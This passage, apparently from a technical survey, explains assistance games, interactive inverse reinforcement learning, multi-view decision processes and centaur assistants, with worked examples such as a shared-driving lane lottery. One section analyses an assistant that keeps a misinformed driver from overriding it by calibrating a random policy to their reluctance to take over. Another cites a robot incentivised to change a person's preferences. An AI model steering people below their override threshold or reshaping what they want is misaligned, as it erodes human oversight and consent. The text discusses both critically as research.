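3. The assistant sees either the whole of π₂ or one path that the pair took, and updates its estimate of the rewards.

The assistant never sees the rewards themselves. Both players know how actions affect the state.

Once the assistant has committed, the person can treat it as part of the surroundings. If the person takes action b in state s, the next state is s′ with probability

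P(s′ | s, b) = Σ π₁(a | s) p(s′ | s, a, b), with the sum over the assistant's actions a

If an assistant unlocks the north door half the time, walking north works half the time. By choosing a policy, the assistant therefore chooses the MDP in which the person acts. The states, the person's actions and the rewards stay the same, and only the effects of those actions change.

### What a response rules out

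Suppose the person always responds optimally. A reward function r then fits a response if and only if, for every action b,

(P_π − P_b)(I − γP_π)⁻¹ r ≥ 0

Here P_π is the table of transition probabilities when both players follow their policies, P_b is the table when the person takes action b instead, and I is the identity matrix. (I − γP_π)⁻¹ r gives the value of every state under the two policies. Each row of the inequality therefore requires that, in one state, the person's chosen action leads on average to at least as much value as b would.

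These inequalities are linear in r and accumulate from one episode to the next. The reward functions that satisfy all of them form the *feasible set*. In the hallway, the first response gives A ≥ B and A ≥ C, which leaves a third of the possible reward functions if all orders are equally likely. With the door to A shut, the next response adds B ≥ C, which leaves a sixth.

A person's responses can't show whether their rewards are 3, 2 and 1, or 30, 20 and 10, or 2, 1 and 0. These rewards differ only by a *positive affine transformation*, which multiplies every reward by a positive number and adds the same constant to each. It changes the value of every policy in the same way, so the person's choices stay the same. Amin and Singh compare the multiplication to counting in cents instead of dollars. The ambiguity is harmless because the same joint policies are optimal under all these reward functions.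 A constant reward function also fits every response, since someone who likes all states equally might do anything.

Changing the environment also reduces the more troublesome ambiguity of shaping, because the transition probabilities determine which shaping terms leave behavior unchanged. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch proved in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) that two suitably different environments are typically enough to identify a noisily rational agent's rewards up to an added constant. Knowing the amount of noise fixes the scale of the rewards.

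### When one environment is enough

Kleine Büning and colleagues prove that a single episode can be enough to identify the person's reward function. Their Theorem 2 assumes that the person responds optimally and that the assistant's policies can produce any transition probabilities. Under these assumptions, there is an assistant policy with an optimal response that fits only the true reward function and its positive affine transformations.

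The three rooms show how the proof works. In the environment it prescribes for rewards of 3, 2 and 1, the person is in one of the rooms and has two actions. The "shuffle" action leads to each room with probability 1/3. The alternative depends on the room:

| Person is in | Alternative leads to | Choosing "shuffle" implies |
|---|---|---|
| A | B for certain | A + C ≥ 2B |
| B | A or C, with equal chances | 2B ≥ A + C |
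| C | B with probability 1/3, C with probability 2/3 | A ≥ C |

Shuffling leads to a room worth 2 on average. The alternatives average 2, 2 and 4/3, so shuffling is an optimal choice everywhere. A person who always shuffles shows that B's value is exactly halfway between those of A and C, and that A is worth at least as much as C.

However, the person in this example is indifferent in rooms A and B. If they break one of these ties the other way, the first two inequalities become identical and no longer determine the value of B. The general proof likewise leaves the person indifferent in all but one state. The assistant must also know the true rewards to build the environment, because rooms worth 3, 2.5 and 1 would need different probabilities. The theorem is therefore more useful for checking a guess than for finding one. As Kleine Büning and colleagues point out, the assistant can build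 the ideal environment for any guess and see whether the response rules out all the others.

Amin and Singh had already shown how to use several environments to find an agent's rewards without knowing them first. Their experimenter pairs up the states and lets the agent choose where to stay in each pair, which halves the number of candidates for the best state. Repeating this finds the best state, and a similar procedure finds the worst. The experimenter then has the agent choose between each other state and a gamble on those two, and adjusts the odds until the agent is nearly indifferent. With 1,024 states and a precision of 1% of the reward range, this takes about 27 experiments (10 to find the best state, 10 to find the worst and 7 to adjust the odds), if each one reveals the agent's choice in every state.

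Both results depend on the experimenter being able to send the agent anywhere. Kleine Büning and colleagues call this assumption very strong, and Amin and Singh call it unrealistic. A household robot, for example, can shut a door, but it can't make a step north lead to a random room.

### Learning while helping

For an optimal partner, Kleine Büning and colleagues propose an algorithm that works with whatever influence the assistant has. It considers only reward functions whose values are non-negative and add up to 1, which loses nothing because of the affine ambiguity. After each response, it adds the new inequalities and draws a random weight for each state. It then uses a linear program to find the feasible reward function with the largest weighted sum. If that function is constant, it draws new weights. Otherwise it computes the best joint policy for the function and commits to the assistant's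 half of that policy. An optimal partner does at least as well as the policy's other half would, so the pair earns the maximum reward if the chosen reward function is correct.

The assistant picks the environment that would be best if its latest guess about the person were true, and never picks one because it would be informative. It learns when the person does something that the guess can't explain.

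Average regret falls to zero if two conditions hold. First, whenever a non-constant guess leads to a suboptimal joint policy, the person must have some optimal response that would be a mistake if the guess were true. Second, the person must choose at random among equally good responses, so that this response has a chance of appearing. Each guess that leads to a suboptimal policy then has a positive chance of eliminating a whole group of reward functions, and there are finitely many groups. The proof doesn't establish how many episodes this takes.

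The condition can easily fail. If the assistant could open only one door in the hallway at a time, the person would go through that door and never show which room they preferred. The assistant would keep opening the wrong doors, and average regret would stay above zero.

### A partner who makes mistakes

Kleine Büning and colleagues also consider a Boltzmann-rational partner whose β is unknown. The assistant sees only the paths that the pair takes, and applies Bayes' rule to the rewards and β together:

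P(r, β | paths) ∝ P(r) · P(β) · Π P(b | s, π₁, r, β)

The likelihood is the product of the Boltzmann probabilities of the person's actions at every step of every path, each computed for the environment the assistant had created at the time. The prior is uniform over rewards r and exponential over β. The assistant approximates the posterior with a random walk through pairs of r and β that spends more time at more probable pairs, then plans with the average r and β.

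A person's mistakes can reveal how strongly they prefer one option to another. If only A and B are open, a perfectly rational person who prefers A always goes to A, which doesn't show how much better they think it is. A person with β = 1 who values A at 1 more than B goes to A about 2.7 times as often as B, so an observer can work out the difference in value from the frequencies. In *Inverse Game Theory for Stackelberg Games*, Wu, Fang and colleagues (2022) prove that if an observer can see the person's choice probabilities exactly, the number of commitments needed to recover the person's utilities equals the number of actions the committing side has, however many actions the person has. The result assumes that the observer already knows β.

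Planning becomes harder because a single commitment may no longer be best from every state. Suppose a person at a fork can turn left to a room worth 3 or turn right, and the assistant decides whether the right-hand path leads to a room worth 1 or to an empty room. For someone already on that path, the room worth 1 is better. But at the fork, a person with β = 1 turns left 88% of the time if the right-hand room is worth 1, for an average reward of 2.76, and 95% of the time if it is empty, for an average of 2.86. From the fork, the assistant therefore does better by committing to the empty room.

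This rules out the usual planning method, which builds one policy that is best from every state. Kleine Büning and colleagues use an approximation that separately tracks what the person expects and what the pair will actually get. In simulations, this approximation earned more than the assistant's half of the best joint policy, especially with less rational partners. The two were almost equal at β = 20.

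### The Maze-Maker results

In the Maze-Maker environment, a person and an AI assistant move a cart around a 7 by 7 grid to collect three rewards worth 1, 2 and 3. Each reward disappears when the cart reaches it, and only the person knows where the rewards are. All the doors between squares are locked, and at each step the assistant unlocks two of the four around the cart. The person then tries to move the cart, but one time in five it goes to a random neighbouring square instead. The 49 cart positions and 8 combinations of remaining rewards make 392 states. Kleine Büning and colleagues also tested randomly generated Markov decision processes with 200 states and four actions for each player.

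A program simulated the person in every experiment. When the simulated person acted optimally and their whole policy was visible, the interactive assistant's regret per episode, averaged over 5 runs, fell well below that of standard IRL within a few episodes. But standard IRL was given only the response to one randomly chosen policy, so it had much less to learn from.

The comparison with a Boltzmann partner (β = 10) was fairer, because both methods received a new path in every episode. Standard IRL's paths came from the first environment, while the interactive assistant's came from changing environments. Over 10 runs both methods improved, but the interactive assistant estimated the rewards much better. This is good evidence that an assistant learns more from new environments than from repeated observation of an old one. It doesn't show whether the assistant's choice of environments mattered,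 because no competing method received randomly chosen new environments.

Kleine Buening (also spelled Kleine Büning), Villin and Dimitrakakis (2022) made that comparison in *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Their learner picks the environment where it expects its current best policy to fall furthest short of what it could achieve if it knew the rewards. In a maze with three goals, a simulated expert always went to the nearest one, so a fixed maze revealed only that goal. The learner identified all three goals from three mazes it chose, but not from randomly generated ones.

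They also tested a continuous maze and three simulated bodies that hop, run and swim. Each method saw 50 demonstrations, and they scored the learned rewards in new environments, with 0 for random behaviour and 100 for the expert:

| Task | Chosen environments | Random environments | One environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous maze | 71 | 53 | 52 |
| Hopper | 52 | 56 | 34 |
| HalfCheetah | 35 | 40 | 16 |
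| Swimmer | 69 | 53 | 44 |

Choosing the environments helped in the maze and with the swimmer, but for the other two bodies, varying them at random worked at least as well. The standard errors range from 2 to 13 points, so the smaller differences are weak evidence.

### What probing costs the person

If the assistant shuts the door to room A, the person gets B instead and loses 1 that day. What the assistant learns is useful only if it later has to choose between B and C for the person. Without that information, it would choose wrongly half the time and lose an average of 0.5 per choice, so shutting the door is worthwhile only if it expects more than two such choices. Asking "B or C?" would usually cause a smaller loss.

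In Interactive IRL, the assistant learns during the task itself, so such losses count as regret. Methods that choose environments for demonstrations are usually designed to reduce the number of demonstrations instead. For example, *Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Gould and colleagues, 2025) selects the scenarios expected to be most informative for a person to demonstrate.

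*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) added a guarantee for a learner that first cycles through the available environments and then picks whichever it expects to provide the most new information. After the first phase, the worst loss in any available environment shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations, at a rate that doesn't depend on the number of environments. On sets of 100 random mazes, a version without the first phase needed 20 demonstrations to do as well as simple cycling with 100.

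That learner often chose mazes in which every goal was out of reach. A simulated expert in such a maze wanders evenly, which shows that no open square is worth more than another. This is informative, but a person would have to spend the demonstration in a maze they can't solve. The rule of Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis generally avoids these mazes because when no policy can get much reward, the learner's policy can't be much worse than the best one.

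### If the person misjudges the options

Interactive IRL also requires the person to know the assistant's policy before acting. In the Maze-Maker, the person must know which two doors will open in each of 392 states, and learn a new list every episode. *When Should a Leader Act Suboptimally?* (Karabag, Smith and colleagues, 2023) studies people and machines that must infer a leader's policy from its past behaviour, as a pedestrian judges a car by how often it has stopped. It shows that, for a range of games, the resulting loss at the kth encounter is at most proportional to 1/√k, and smaller for less random policies. In its simulated-driving study with human participants, less random policies earned more. But the leader keeps the same policy throughout, whereas an assistant that changes its policy every episode gives people little time to learn it.

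A person who doesn't know what the assistant will do may be wrong about which doors are open. The inequalities use the true transition probabilities, on the assumption that the person does too. Suppose the door to A is open but the person thinks it is shut and goes to B. The assistant adds B ≥ A. If the person goes to A the next day, the assistant adds A ≥ B and concludes that the two rooms are worth the same. The linear program will never find a contradiction, because a constant reward function satisfies all such inequalities. Using the Bayesian version, the assistant would explain the visit to B as noise or a weaker preference for A, like the assistant in the café example that allowed only for noise.

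## The shared-driving model: helping a person who misjudges the world

The Maze-Maker assistant assumes that the person shares its view of how the world works, so a person who is wrong about a door misleads it. Dimitrakakis, Parkes and colleagues had dropped that assumption five years earlier, in *Multi-View Decision Processes* (2017). Their motivating example is a self-driving car that lets a human driver take over. The driver and the software have the same goal for the journey. But people tend to give too much weight to rare events such as crashes, so the driver may take over when it would be better not to.

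A *multi-view decision process* is a game between two players who share one reward function and see the same states, but disagree about the effects of actions. The assistant's transition probabilities, μ₁, are the true ones, and the person's, μ₂, may be wrong. The assistant knows both, and it also knows what the person wants. The only remaining gap is the person's possible misjudgment of what actions do, which assistance games leave out.

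As in the Maze-Maker, the assistant commits to a policy π₁ before the person responds. Write u₁ for the expected total reward under the true model and u₂ for the same total under the person's model. The assistant looks for the π₁ that maximises

u₁(π₁, B(π₁)), where B(π₁) is the policy π₂ that maximises u₂(π₁, π₂)

If several responses look equally good to the person, the assistant allows for the worst of them.

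Shared driving is an *intervention game*, a special case in which the person can either do nothing, which lets the assistant's action go ahead, or override it with another action and incur a penalty for the effort of taking over. Without this penalty, the person might always prefer to drive manually and ignore the assistant. Adding these options and the penalty turns any MDP into an intervention game.

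### Fast lane or slow lane

Suppose the fast lane gives a reward of 10, or −10 if there is an accident, and the slow lane always gives 6. The true accident risk is 1%, but the person believes it is 25%. Overriding carries a penalty of 0.5.

| | True value | Value in the person's view |
|---|---|---|
| Fast lane, no override | 9.8 | 5 |
| Slow lane, no override | 6 | 6 |
| Override to the slow lane | 5.5 | 5.5 |
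| Override to the fast lane | 9.3 | 4.5 |

An assistant that assumes the person knows the true risk will choose the fast lane. The person thinks the fast lane is worth 5 and overriding is worth 5.5, so they override and the pair gets 5.5. If the assistant drives slowly from the start, the pair gets 6.

The assistant can do better by committing to a lottery. If it takes the fast lane with probability q, the person thinks doing nothing is worth 5q + 6(1 − q), or 6 − q. This is more than 5.5 as long as q is below one half. The true value is 9.8q + 6(1 − q), or 6 + 3.8q. The assistant can therefore keep the person from overriding and earn the pair almost 7.9 by taking the fast lane just under half the time.

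The lottery works because both players act at the same time, so the person must decide whether to override before seeing which lane the lottery picked. If the person could see the lane first, they would override whenever it was the fast one, and the pair would average less than 6.

The result also depends on how much the person loses by overriding the assistant. If that loss, k, is between 0 and 1, the assistant can take the fast lane with a probability of just under k, which is worth almost 6 + 3.8k. If k is 0, the assistant can do no better than drive slowly. If k is more than 1, the person never overrides and the pair gets the full 9.8.

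### A bound on the loss

Dimitrakakis and colleagues show that knowing the person's model never hurts the assistant. The best pair of policies is worth at least as much as the best commitment, which is worth at least as much as the naive policy of treating the person as correct. In the lane example, the three are worth 9.8, almost 7.9 and 5.5, respectively.

They also limit how much the naive policy can lose. Let d be the largest L1 gap between the two models, which means adding up the differences in probability over all possible next states and taking the state and actions where the sum is largest. The naive policy then falls short of the best pair of policies by at most

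2γd / (1 − γ)²

For any pair of policies, the two models' predicted totals differ by at most γd/(1 − γ)². The person's response looks at least as good to them as the one the assistant hoped for. Converting the predicted totals for both responses to the true model can introduce this error twice, which explains the factor of 2.

The bound is too weak to be useful in most cases. Rewards in this model lie between 0 and 1, so at γ = 0.95 the total can't exceed 1/(1 − 0.95), or 20. The bound at that γ is 760d, which exceeds 20 when d is above about 0.026. Past that point the bound is uninformative, because the naive policy can't lose more than 20 anyway. For an event that either happens or doesn't, d is twice the difference in probability, so a d of 0.026 is a disagreement of only 1.3 percentage points. The driver's disagreement about accidents is 24 points, which makes d equal to 0.48.

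All results of this kind share part of the weakness. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (2024) shows that the usual bounds on errors in predicted value are quite loose, and become uninformative at large discount factors, because of how they let errors in probability compound. It derives a tight bound that grows less than proportionally with the error in the transition probabilities.

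Dimitrakakis and colleagues give a second bound, which depends on how far the person's actual response differs from the one the assistant wanted. This bound can be much more informative, because a large error about the world may leave the person's behaviour unchanged. If the person put the accident risk at 20%, the fast lane would look worth 6 to them and they would not intervene. The gap d would still be 0.38, but the pair would lose nothing.

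### Real and perceived influence

The second bound uses a quantity called *influence*. In each state, a player's influence is the largest total change they can make to the probabilities of the next state by switching actions while the other player's action stays the same. The assistant has a real influence, calculated with μ₁, and a perceived influence, calculated with μ₂. Suppose the slow lane has no accidents, and consider only whether an accident happens. Changing lanes shifts the probabilities of an accident and of no accident by 0.01 each in reality, for an influence of 0.02, but by 0.25 each in the person's view, for an influence of 0.5.

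The distance between two policies is the largest value, across all states, of the difference in their action probabilities multiplied by the influence. A policy change can therefore be small in reality but large in the person's view, or the reverse.

Theorem 1 uses this to show when an assistant can improve on the naive policy. Call the naive policy π̄₁ and the person's response to it π̂₂. If the person were certain to stick to π̂₂, the assistant could switch to its own best reply, π̂₁, and gain some amount Δ. But the person may respond differently to the new policy, so the assistant switches only part of the way. It mixes the two policies in proportions that keep π̂₂ the person's best response. If Δ is positive, the gain is at least

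Δ − γD₁/(1 − γ)² + (δ/2)(D₁/D₂)

Here D₁ is the distance between π̄₁ and π̂₁ according to the assistant's real influence, and D₂ is the same distance according to its perceived influence. δ is how much better π̂₂ looks to the person than any other response to the naive policy. The last term is large when the person strongly prefers their response and the assistant's change of policy matters more than the person thinks.

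The theorem gives no guarantee in the lane example. The person overrides the naive policy, and once they do, the assistant's choice of lane makes no difference, so Δ is zero. The lottery helps by changing the person's response, while the theorem only covers gains that leave the response as it was. Even where Δ is positive, the second term is 380D₁ at γ = 0.95, which can easily outweigh the rest. One reviewer, in the comments that NIPS published on *Multi-View Decision Processes* (2017), found it hard to tell whether these bounds "say anything non-trivial". (NIPS is the machine-learning conference now called NeurIPS.)

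### Computing a commitment

Finding the best commitment is NP-hard, so no efficient algorithm can always do it unless P = NP. This is because different beliefs can have the same effect as different goals. If an action is good for one player and bad for the other, one can rewrite the game so that both want the same thing, but the first player expects the action to lead to a good state and the second expects a bad one. Earlier work had shown that finding the best commitment in stochastic games is NP-hard. Dimitrakakis and colleagues use a construction of this kind to turn any two-player stochastic game into a multi-view decision process.

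The person's choice now also depends on what the assistant has committed to do later. As with the noisy partner in the Maze-Maker, there may be no policy that is best from every state, and the best policy may depend on which states the pair has already visited.

Dimitrakakis and colleagues therefore use an approximate method called backward induction:

1. Start at the last step and work towards the first, keeping a record of what the rest of the journey is worth to each player under that player's model.
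2. In each state, take each action the person might choose. Use a linear program to find the assistant's action probabilities that earn the most under the true model, on condition that the person prefers that action to all others.
3. Keep the best of these solutions, record its value for both players, and move back one step.

In the lane example, the person has three possible actions. They do nothing if q is at most one half, and the best such lottery is worth 7.9. They override to the slow lane if q is at least one half, which is worth 5.5. No lottery makes them override to the fast lane. The algorithm picks the first solution. (The assistant then needs to go slightly below one half, because at exactly one half the person is indifferent.)

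The algorithm settles the later steps first, so it can't commit to a less valuable later step to gain the person's cooperation now. There is no guarantee of how close it comes to the best commitment, as one of the NIPS reviewers complained.

### The highway and food-and-shelter simulations

Dimitrakakis and colleagues tested the algorithm in two simulated tasks, each lasting 100 steps with γ = 0.95. In both, a program played the person. It had access to the assistant's policy and responded perfectly according to the wrong model.

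The highway has several lanes, and the faster ones are riskier. The simulated driver overestimates the chance of an accident by a factor of up to 50. In the other task, the pair looks for food on a 5 by 5 grid while maintaining a shelter that may collapse. The simulated person overestimates how often moves go wrong, especially diagonal ones. The table lists the policies compared and what each would earn in the lane example:

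| Policy | Assumptions | Lane example |
|---|---|---|
| OPT | Both players have the true model | 9.8 |
| MIXED | The assistant knows the person's model and may use lotteries | almost 7.9 |
| PURE | As MIXED, but without lotteries | 6 |
| STAT | Repeats the best single-step rule from the first 25 steps of PURE | 6 |
| HUMAN | Both players use the person's wrong model | 6 |
| NAIVE | The assistant supposes that the person has the true model | 5.5 |

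When the researchers varied the penalty for overriding, they held the person's error factor at 25 on the highway and 0.25 in the food-and-shelter task. A factor of 0 means the person's model is correct, and higher factors bring the person closer to treating every outcome as equally likely. When they varied the error factor, they held the penalty at 0.15 on the highway and 0.1 in the food-and-shelter task.

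MIXED, PURE and STAT all did considerably better than NAIVE and HUMAN. When the penalty for overriding was small, NAIVE did worse than HUMAN, so an assistant that assumed the person was right about the world got less reward than one that adopted the person's mistakes. The lane example shows why. The car ends up in the slow lane under both policies, but under NAIVE the person has to override the assistant to put it there, which incurs the penalty.

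As the penalty for overriding increased, every policy except HUMAN came closer to OPT. On the highway, this result is hard to interpret because the same setting also increased the penalty for driving slowly. The food-and-shelter task varied only the penalty for overriding, so it is better evidence that this penalty restrains a mistaken person.

In the simulations, MIXED did only slightly better than PURE, although in the lane example the whole gain comes from the lottery. With more than two lanes, an assistant often doesn't need a lottery. If a middle lane were truly worth 8 but looked to the person to be worth 5.6, the person would let the assistant use it every time. The simulations therefore support choosing actions that the person will tolerate more than they support choosing at random.

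### Is steering manipulation?

The driver in the lane example is as misinformed at the end of the journey as at the start. The assistant could have tried to correct the mistake, but instead it relied on the driver's reluctance to take over. One can object that this is manipulation, even if the driver benefits. The lottery also brings the driver close to taking over. In their own view, the journey is worth barely more than 5.5, when a slow drive would have been worth 6.

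In the assistant's defence, it pursues the driver's own goals, hides nothing about its policy, and lets the driver override it at any time. The claim that it hides nothing is less convincing outside the model, because nobody can read a car's policy. Dimitrakakis and colleagues say that the person need not be a planner, and that the best response represents the end result of gradual adaptation. But a driver who is still adapting has not meaningfully agreed to the lottery.

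The pair would also get a higher reward if the assistant could tell the driver the true accident risk. Drivers stop overriding the fast lane once they put the risk below 22.5%, and the pair's reward is then 9.8. If the driver averages their own estimate of 25% with the assistant's 1%, they need to give the assistant's figure a weight of only a little over 10% to get below that threshold. But the model doesn't let the assistant share information, and the driver's beliefs never change. It fits best where information doesn't help, as with someone who knows the statistics but is still too frightened to act on them. A later case covers a robot that explains its plan by correcting the person's mental model.

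A machine can also give advice that the person is free to ignore. *Learning to Make Adherence-Aware Advice* (2023) models a machine that predicts how likely a person is to follow its recommendations and gives advice only in critical states. Like the lane assistant, it tries to improve the outcome without changing the person's underlying policy, but the person can see when it is trying to influence them.

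Because the reward function is fixed, the assistant can't change what the person wants, which would be a worse kind of steering. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) gives an example from a cooking task in which people come to enjoy whatever they do. A person begins by caring only about delivering soups. A robot that maximises the person's reward at each moment has an incentive to make them prefer delivering onions, because three onions can be delivered in the time it takes to deliver one plate. An assistant that is good at steering people would need some other safeguard against changing their preferences like this.

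### If the assistant is wrong

Everything so far assumes that the assistant's model is correct. Suppose instead that the driver is right and the accident risk is 25%. The lottery is then worth about 5.5, while the slow lane would have been worth 6. This loss is no larger than the loss from an override, because the driver would have intervened if doing nothing had looked any worse. If either the assistant or the driver must be right, the assistant risks 0.5 to gain 1.9, so the lottery is a better bet than the slow lane when the chance that the assistant is right exceeds 0.5/2.4, or about 21%. If both are wrong, the loss can be larger. At a true risk of 50%, for example, the fast lane would be worth nothing and the lottery about 3.

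A high cost of overriding helps an assistant that is right and protects one that is wrong. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) shows this for a person who receives advice from an AI. Suppose a correct decision earns r, a mistake costs l, and working out the answer oneself takes effort worth λ. A rational person accepts the advice when

P(AI is right) ≥ P(person is right) − λ/(r + l)

If r and l are both 1 and λ is 0.2, the person will defer to an AI whose accuracy is up to 10 percentage points below their own, even when they know both accuracies exactly.

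The assistant can also be wrong about the person. The best lottery leaves the driver almost indifferent between accepting it and overriding, so a small error matters. If the driver thinks the risk is 26% when the assistant expected 25%, they will override and the pair will get 5.5. Taking the fast lane 40% of the time gives slightly less than the best lottery, 7.52, but works for any driver who puts the risk below 26.25%. Taking it 25% of the time gives 6.95 and works for estimates up to 30%. Work on an earlier version of the model supports leaving such a margin. *Multi-view Sequential Games* (Dimitrakakis, Jarboui and colleagues, 2017) reports that an assistant can be useful in simulations without an accurate idea of the person's model of the world.

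### Learning a person's biases from their overrides

Çelikok, Oliehoek and Kaski (2022), in *Best-Response Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Bayes-adaptive POMDPs for Centaurs*, study an assistant that has to find out how the person is mistaken. They call the person and assistant together a *centaur*, after the half-human creature, because the two look like a single decision maker to an outside observer.

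Çelikok and colleagues also change the order of play. At each step the person sees the action the machine proposes, then either allows it or takes a penalty to override it. They consider this more realistic, since people can usually see what a machine is doing but not its whole policy. This removes the advantage of the lottery, because the driver now sees which lane the car is about to take.

To decide whether to override, their simulated person assumes that from the next step onwards the machine will do what they would have done. They therefore override only when

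V(b) − Q(b, a) > c

Here V(b) is the value of acting optimally given the person's belief b about the current state, Q(b, a) is the value of taking the machine's proposed action a and then acting optimally, and c is the penalty for overriding. The person calculates both values with their own model. In the lane example, the fast lane looks 1 point worse to them than the slow lane, which is more than the penalty of 0.5, so they override.

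The machine knows neither the person's bias nor c. An override shows only that the perceived loss was larger than the cost, so the person may be badly mistaken about the risk or may hardly mind taking the wheel. For predicting overrides, this ambiguity is often harmless, because many combinations of bias and cost lead to the same behaviour. An assistant that wanted to correct the person would need to separate them. (The Lunar Lander experiments, which come next, try to recover the false world model itself.)

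The machine uses a particle filter, like the simulated person in Li and colleagues' work. Here each particle is a possible person with a particular bias and cost, and the machine computes in advance how each would act. To choose its next action, it searches through simulated futures with people drawn from this set.

### A detour round the doughnut shop

Çelikok and colleagues' first test uses a variant of Evans and colleagues' street grid. The person wants to eat at a vegan restaurant but gives in to temptation when a doughnut shop is close. The person and the machine agree about the map, so the bias is in how the person values delayed rewards. The person multiplies a reward t steps away by 1/(1 + 7.5t), which falls steeply at first and then levels off. A doughnut gives 10 at once and −10 a step later, while the vegan meal gives −10 and then 20.

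Suppose the restaurant is three steps beyond the doughnut shop. Twenty steps before the shop, the vegan meal is worth 0.053 to this person and the doughnut 0.003, so the person sets out for the restaurant. At the shop door, the doughnut is worth 8.8 and the meal 0.2, so the person stops for a doughnut. These figures leave out a penalty of 0.1 per step.

The machine can avoid this by taking a route that is two steps longer and keeps away from the shop. Whether the person allows it depends on c:

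| Cost of overriding | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0.2 or less | The person overrides whenever they disagree and eats a doughnut |
| Between 0.21 and 0.4 | The person rejects the direct route but allows the detour |
| Above 0.4 | The person allows the direct route |

In the middle case, the machine first tried the direct route. After the person overrode it, the machine updated its beliefs and took the detour in later episodes. This was a large improvement, because the vegan meal is worth 10 in total and the doughnut nothing, but the detour is the best choice only within a narrow range of costs. *Reinforcement Learning Interventions on Boundedly Rational Human Agents in Frictionful Tasks* (2024) describes a more intrusive method, in which an AI temporarily changes the person's discounting or reward, at a cost to itself. The detour changes only the person's options, not how they decide.

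### Food and shelter with an unknown bias

The second test uses the food-and-shelter grid again. Every move fails 10% of the time, but the simulated person believes that straight moves fail 55% of the time and diagonal moves always fail. The person's penalty for overriding the machine is only 0.05. Çelikok and colleagues gave the machine 1,200 particles, one for each combination of 12 bias levels and 100 override penalties. The machine identified the person's model within about 10 of the 100 steps, and then did consistently better than a machine that ignored the person or the person acting alone. In some states it could get the person to allow a diagonal move.

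The comparison with the machine that ignores the person overstates the benefit to the person, because each override subtracts 0.2 from the machine's score, four times the person's own penalty for overriding. The inference was also easier than it would be with real people, because the simulated person followed the assumed rule exactly and had a bias within the range the machine considered. *A Framework for Effective AI Recommendations in Cyber-Physical-Human Systems* (2024) describes a case where such inference may have failed. An AI learned how a simulated machine operator responds to its repair recommendations, but in one test, planning with the learned model did slightly worse than a strategy that ignored the operator. Errors in the model could explain the result.

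Çelikok and colleagues also swapped the two models, so that the machine was wrong and the person was right. A machine that ignored the person did very badly, because the person kept overriding it. The centaur machine learned which actions the person would reject, avoided them, and did about as well as the person alone. It never revised its model of the world, and followed the person only to avoid the penalty for overrides. This protection against the machine's errors also depends on the person being willing to intervene, as this one was when intervening carried a penalty of 0.05.

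### When they disagree about what they have seen

In all these tests, both the person and the machine could see the state. When they can't, they may disagree about what it is, even after making the same observations, and the person may then reject a sensible action. Çelikok and colleagues call this the *belief alignment problem*.

The example is a rover that collects good rocks and avoids bad ones. It can test a rock from far away, but the readings get noisier with distance. The machine correctly believes that the sensor is accurate, while the person thinks that distant readings are almost worthless and wants to drive up to every rock. The machine can't persuade the person by testing from a little closer, because any reading taken at a distance barely changes the person's mind.

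Çelikok and colleagues derive a bound on how fast the two beliefs converge. Let D be the gap between them, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. After one more step, the expected gap is at most

(1 − α)D + 3v√ε − ½(vD / log(1/m))²

Here α measures how much random change in the world brings the two beliefs closer together, and v measures how informative the observations are. The error in the person's model of the sensor is at most ε, and both the person and the machine give every state a probability of at least m. Rocks don't change, so α is zero for the rover, and the machine can narrow the gap only by taking more measurements, which raise v. More measurements may not help if the person is badly wrong about the sensor, because the second term also grows with v.

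Measurements also take time. Suppose the machine and the person both start at 50% for a particular rock, and that a distant reading is right 95% of the time but the person thinks it is right only 55% of the time. One good reading takes the machine to 95% and the person to 55%. The person reaches 95% only after 15 good readings in a row, and by then the rover might have driven to the rock.

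## The Lunar Lander experiments: working out what a user wrongly believes

A newcomer to a spacecraft game may repeatedly fire the engine too late and hit the ground. The same key presses might have landed the craft smoothly if gravity were weaker. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, treat this kind of clumsy control as good control under mistaken beliefs about the game's physics. They look for the physics under which the user's actions would have made sense, then use it to work out what the user was trying to do.

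People hold mistaken ideas about physics. Reddy and colleagues cite a classic study of projectile motion in which people tended to ignore or underestimate inertia. The centaur machine of Çelikok and colleagues chose among listed biases and only had to predict overrides, but an assistant that corrects a user's steering has to know what the user expected to happen.

### Fitting the physics in the user's head

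A user's *internal dynamics* are their beliefs about how actions change the state. Engineers usually learn dynamics by recording states, actions and next states, then fitting a model. This recovers the real physics, but the recordings don't show which next state the user expected, so an observer has to infer it from the user's choices.

Reddy and colleagues assume that the user follows the Boltzmann rule with β = 1, where the value of action a in state s is Q(s, a):

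Q(s, a) = Σ T(s′ | s, a) [ R(s, a, s′) + γ V(s′) ]

V(s) = log Σ exp Q(s, b), with the sum over all actions b

Here T is the internal dynamics, R is the reward, and V is a smoothed version of the maximum in Bellman's equation. Ordinary IRL assumes T is the real dynamics and solves for R. Reddy and colleagues give the user tasks with a known R, such as landing at a marked site, and solve for T. Their algorithm searches for the T and Q that make the recorded actions most probable, with a penalty wherever Q violates the first equation. When there are too many states to check, it applies the penalty to a random sample.

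The algorithm can in principle run without known rewards, but Reddy and colleagues found that the right internal dynamics are then usually too hard to learn. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem gives a reason to expect this difficulty.

Even when the rewards are known, many different beliefs about how the lander responds to the keys can fit the same behaviour. If a user has only steered towards one target, a belief that every key leads straight to that target explains everything they did. Recording several tasks rules out this explanation, because the same belief can't account for the keys they press on the way to a different target.

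A second remedy, the *action intent prior*, assumes that the user only expects outcomes that some real action could produce:

T(s′ | s, a) = Σ T_real(s′ | s, c) f(c | s, a), with the sum over actions c

The term f(c | s, a) is the probability that a user who presses button a in state s wants the effect of button c. This treats a user's mistaken beliefs about physics as confusion over which button does what. It excludes a belief in teleportation, but it also excludes milder false beliefs about outcomes that no button can produce.

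### From the intended state to the right button

Suppose the "left" key moves a cart down and the "up" key moves it left, but the user thinks the keys do what their labels suggest. When the user presses "left", the assistant infers that they expect the cart to move one square left, so it executes "up". In general, the assistant picks the action whose real outcome is closest to the one the user expected. Reddy and colleagues call this *internal-to-real dynamics transfer*.

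The assistant doesn't need to know the user's final goal. Many other systems that share control of a robot with a person keep a probability for each goal that person might have. *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* (2026) extends that approach from fixed locations and previously seen behaviours to subtasks such as "open the oven", which can change along the way.
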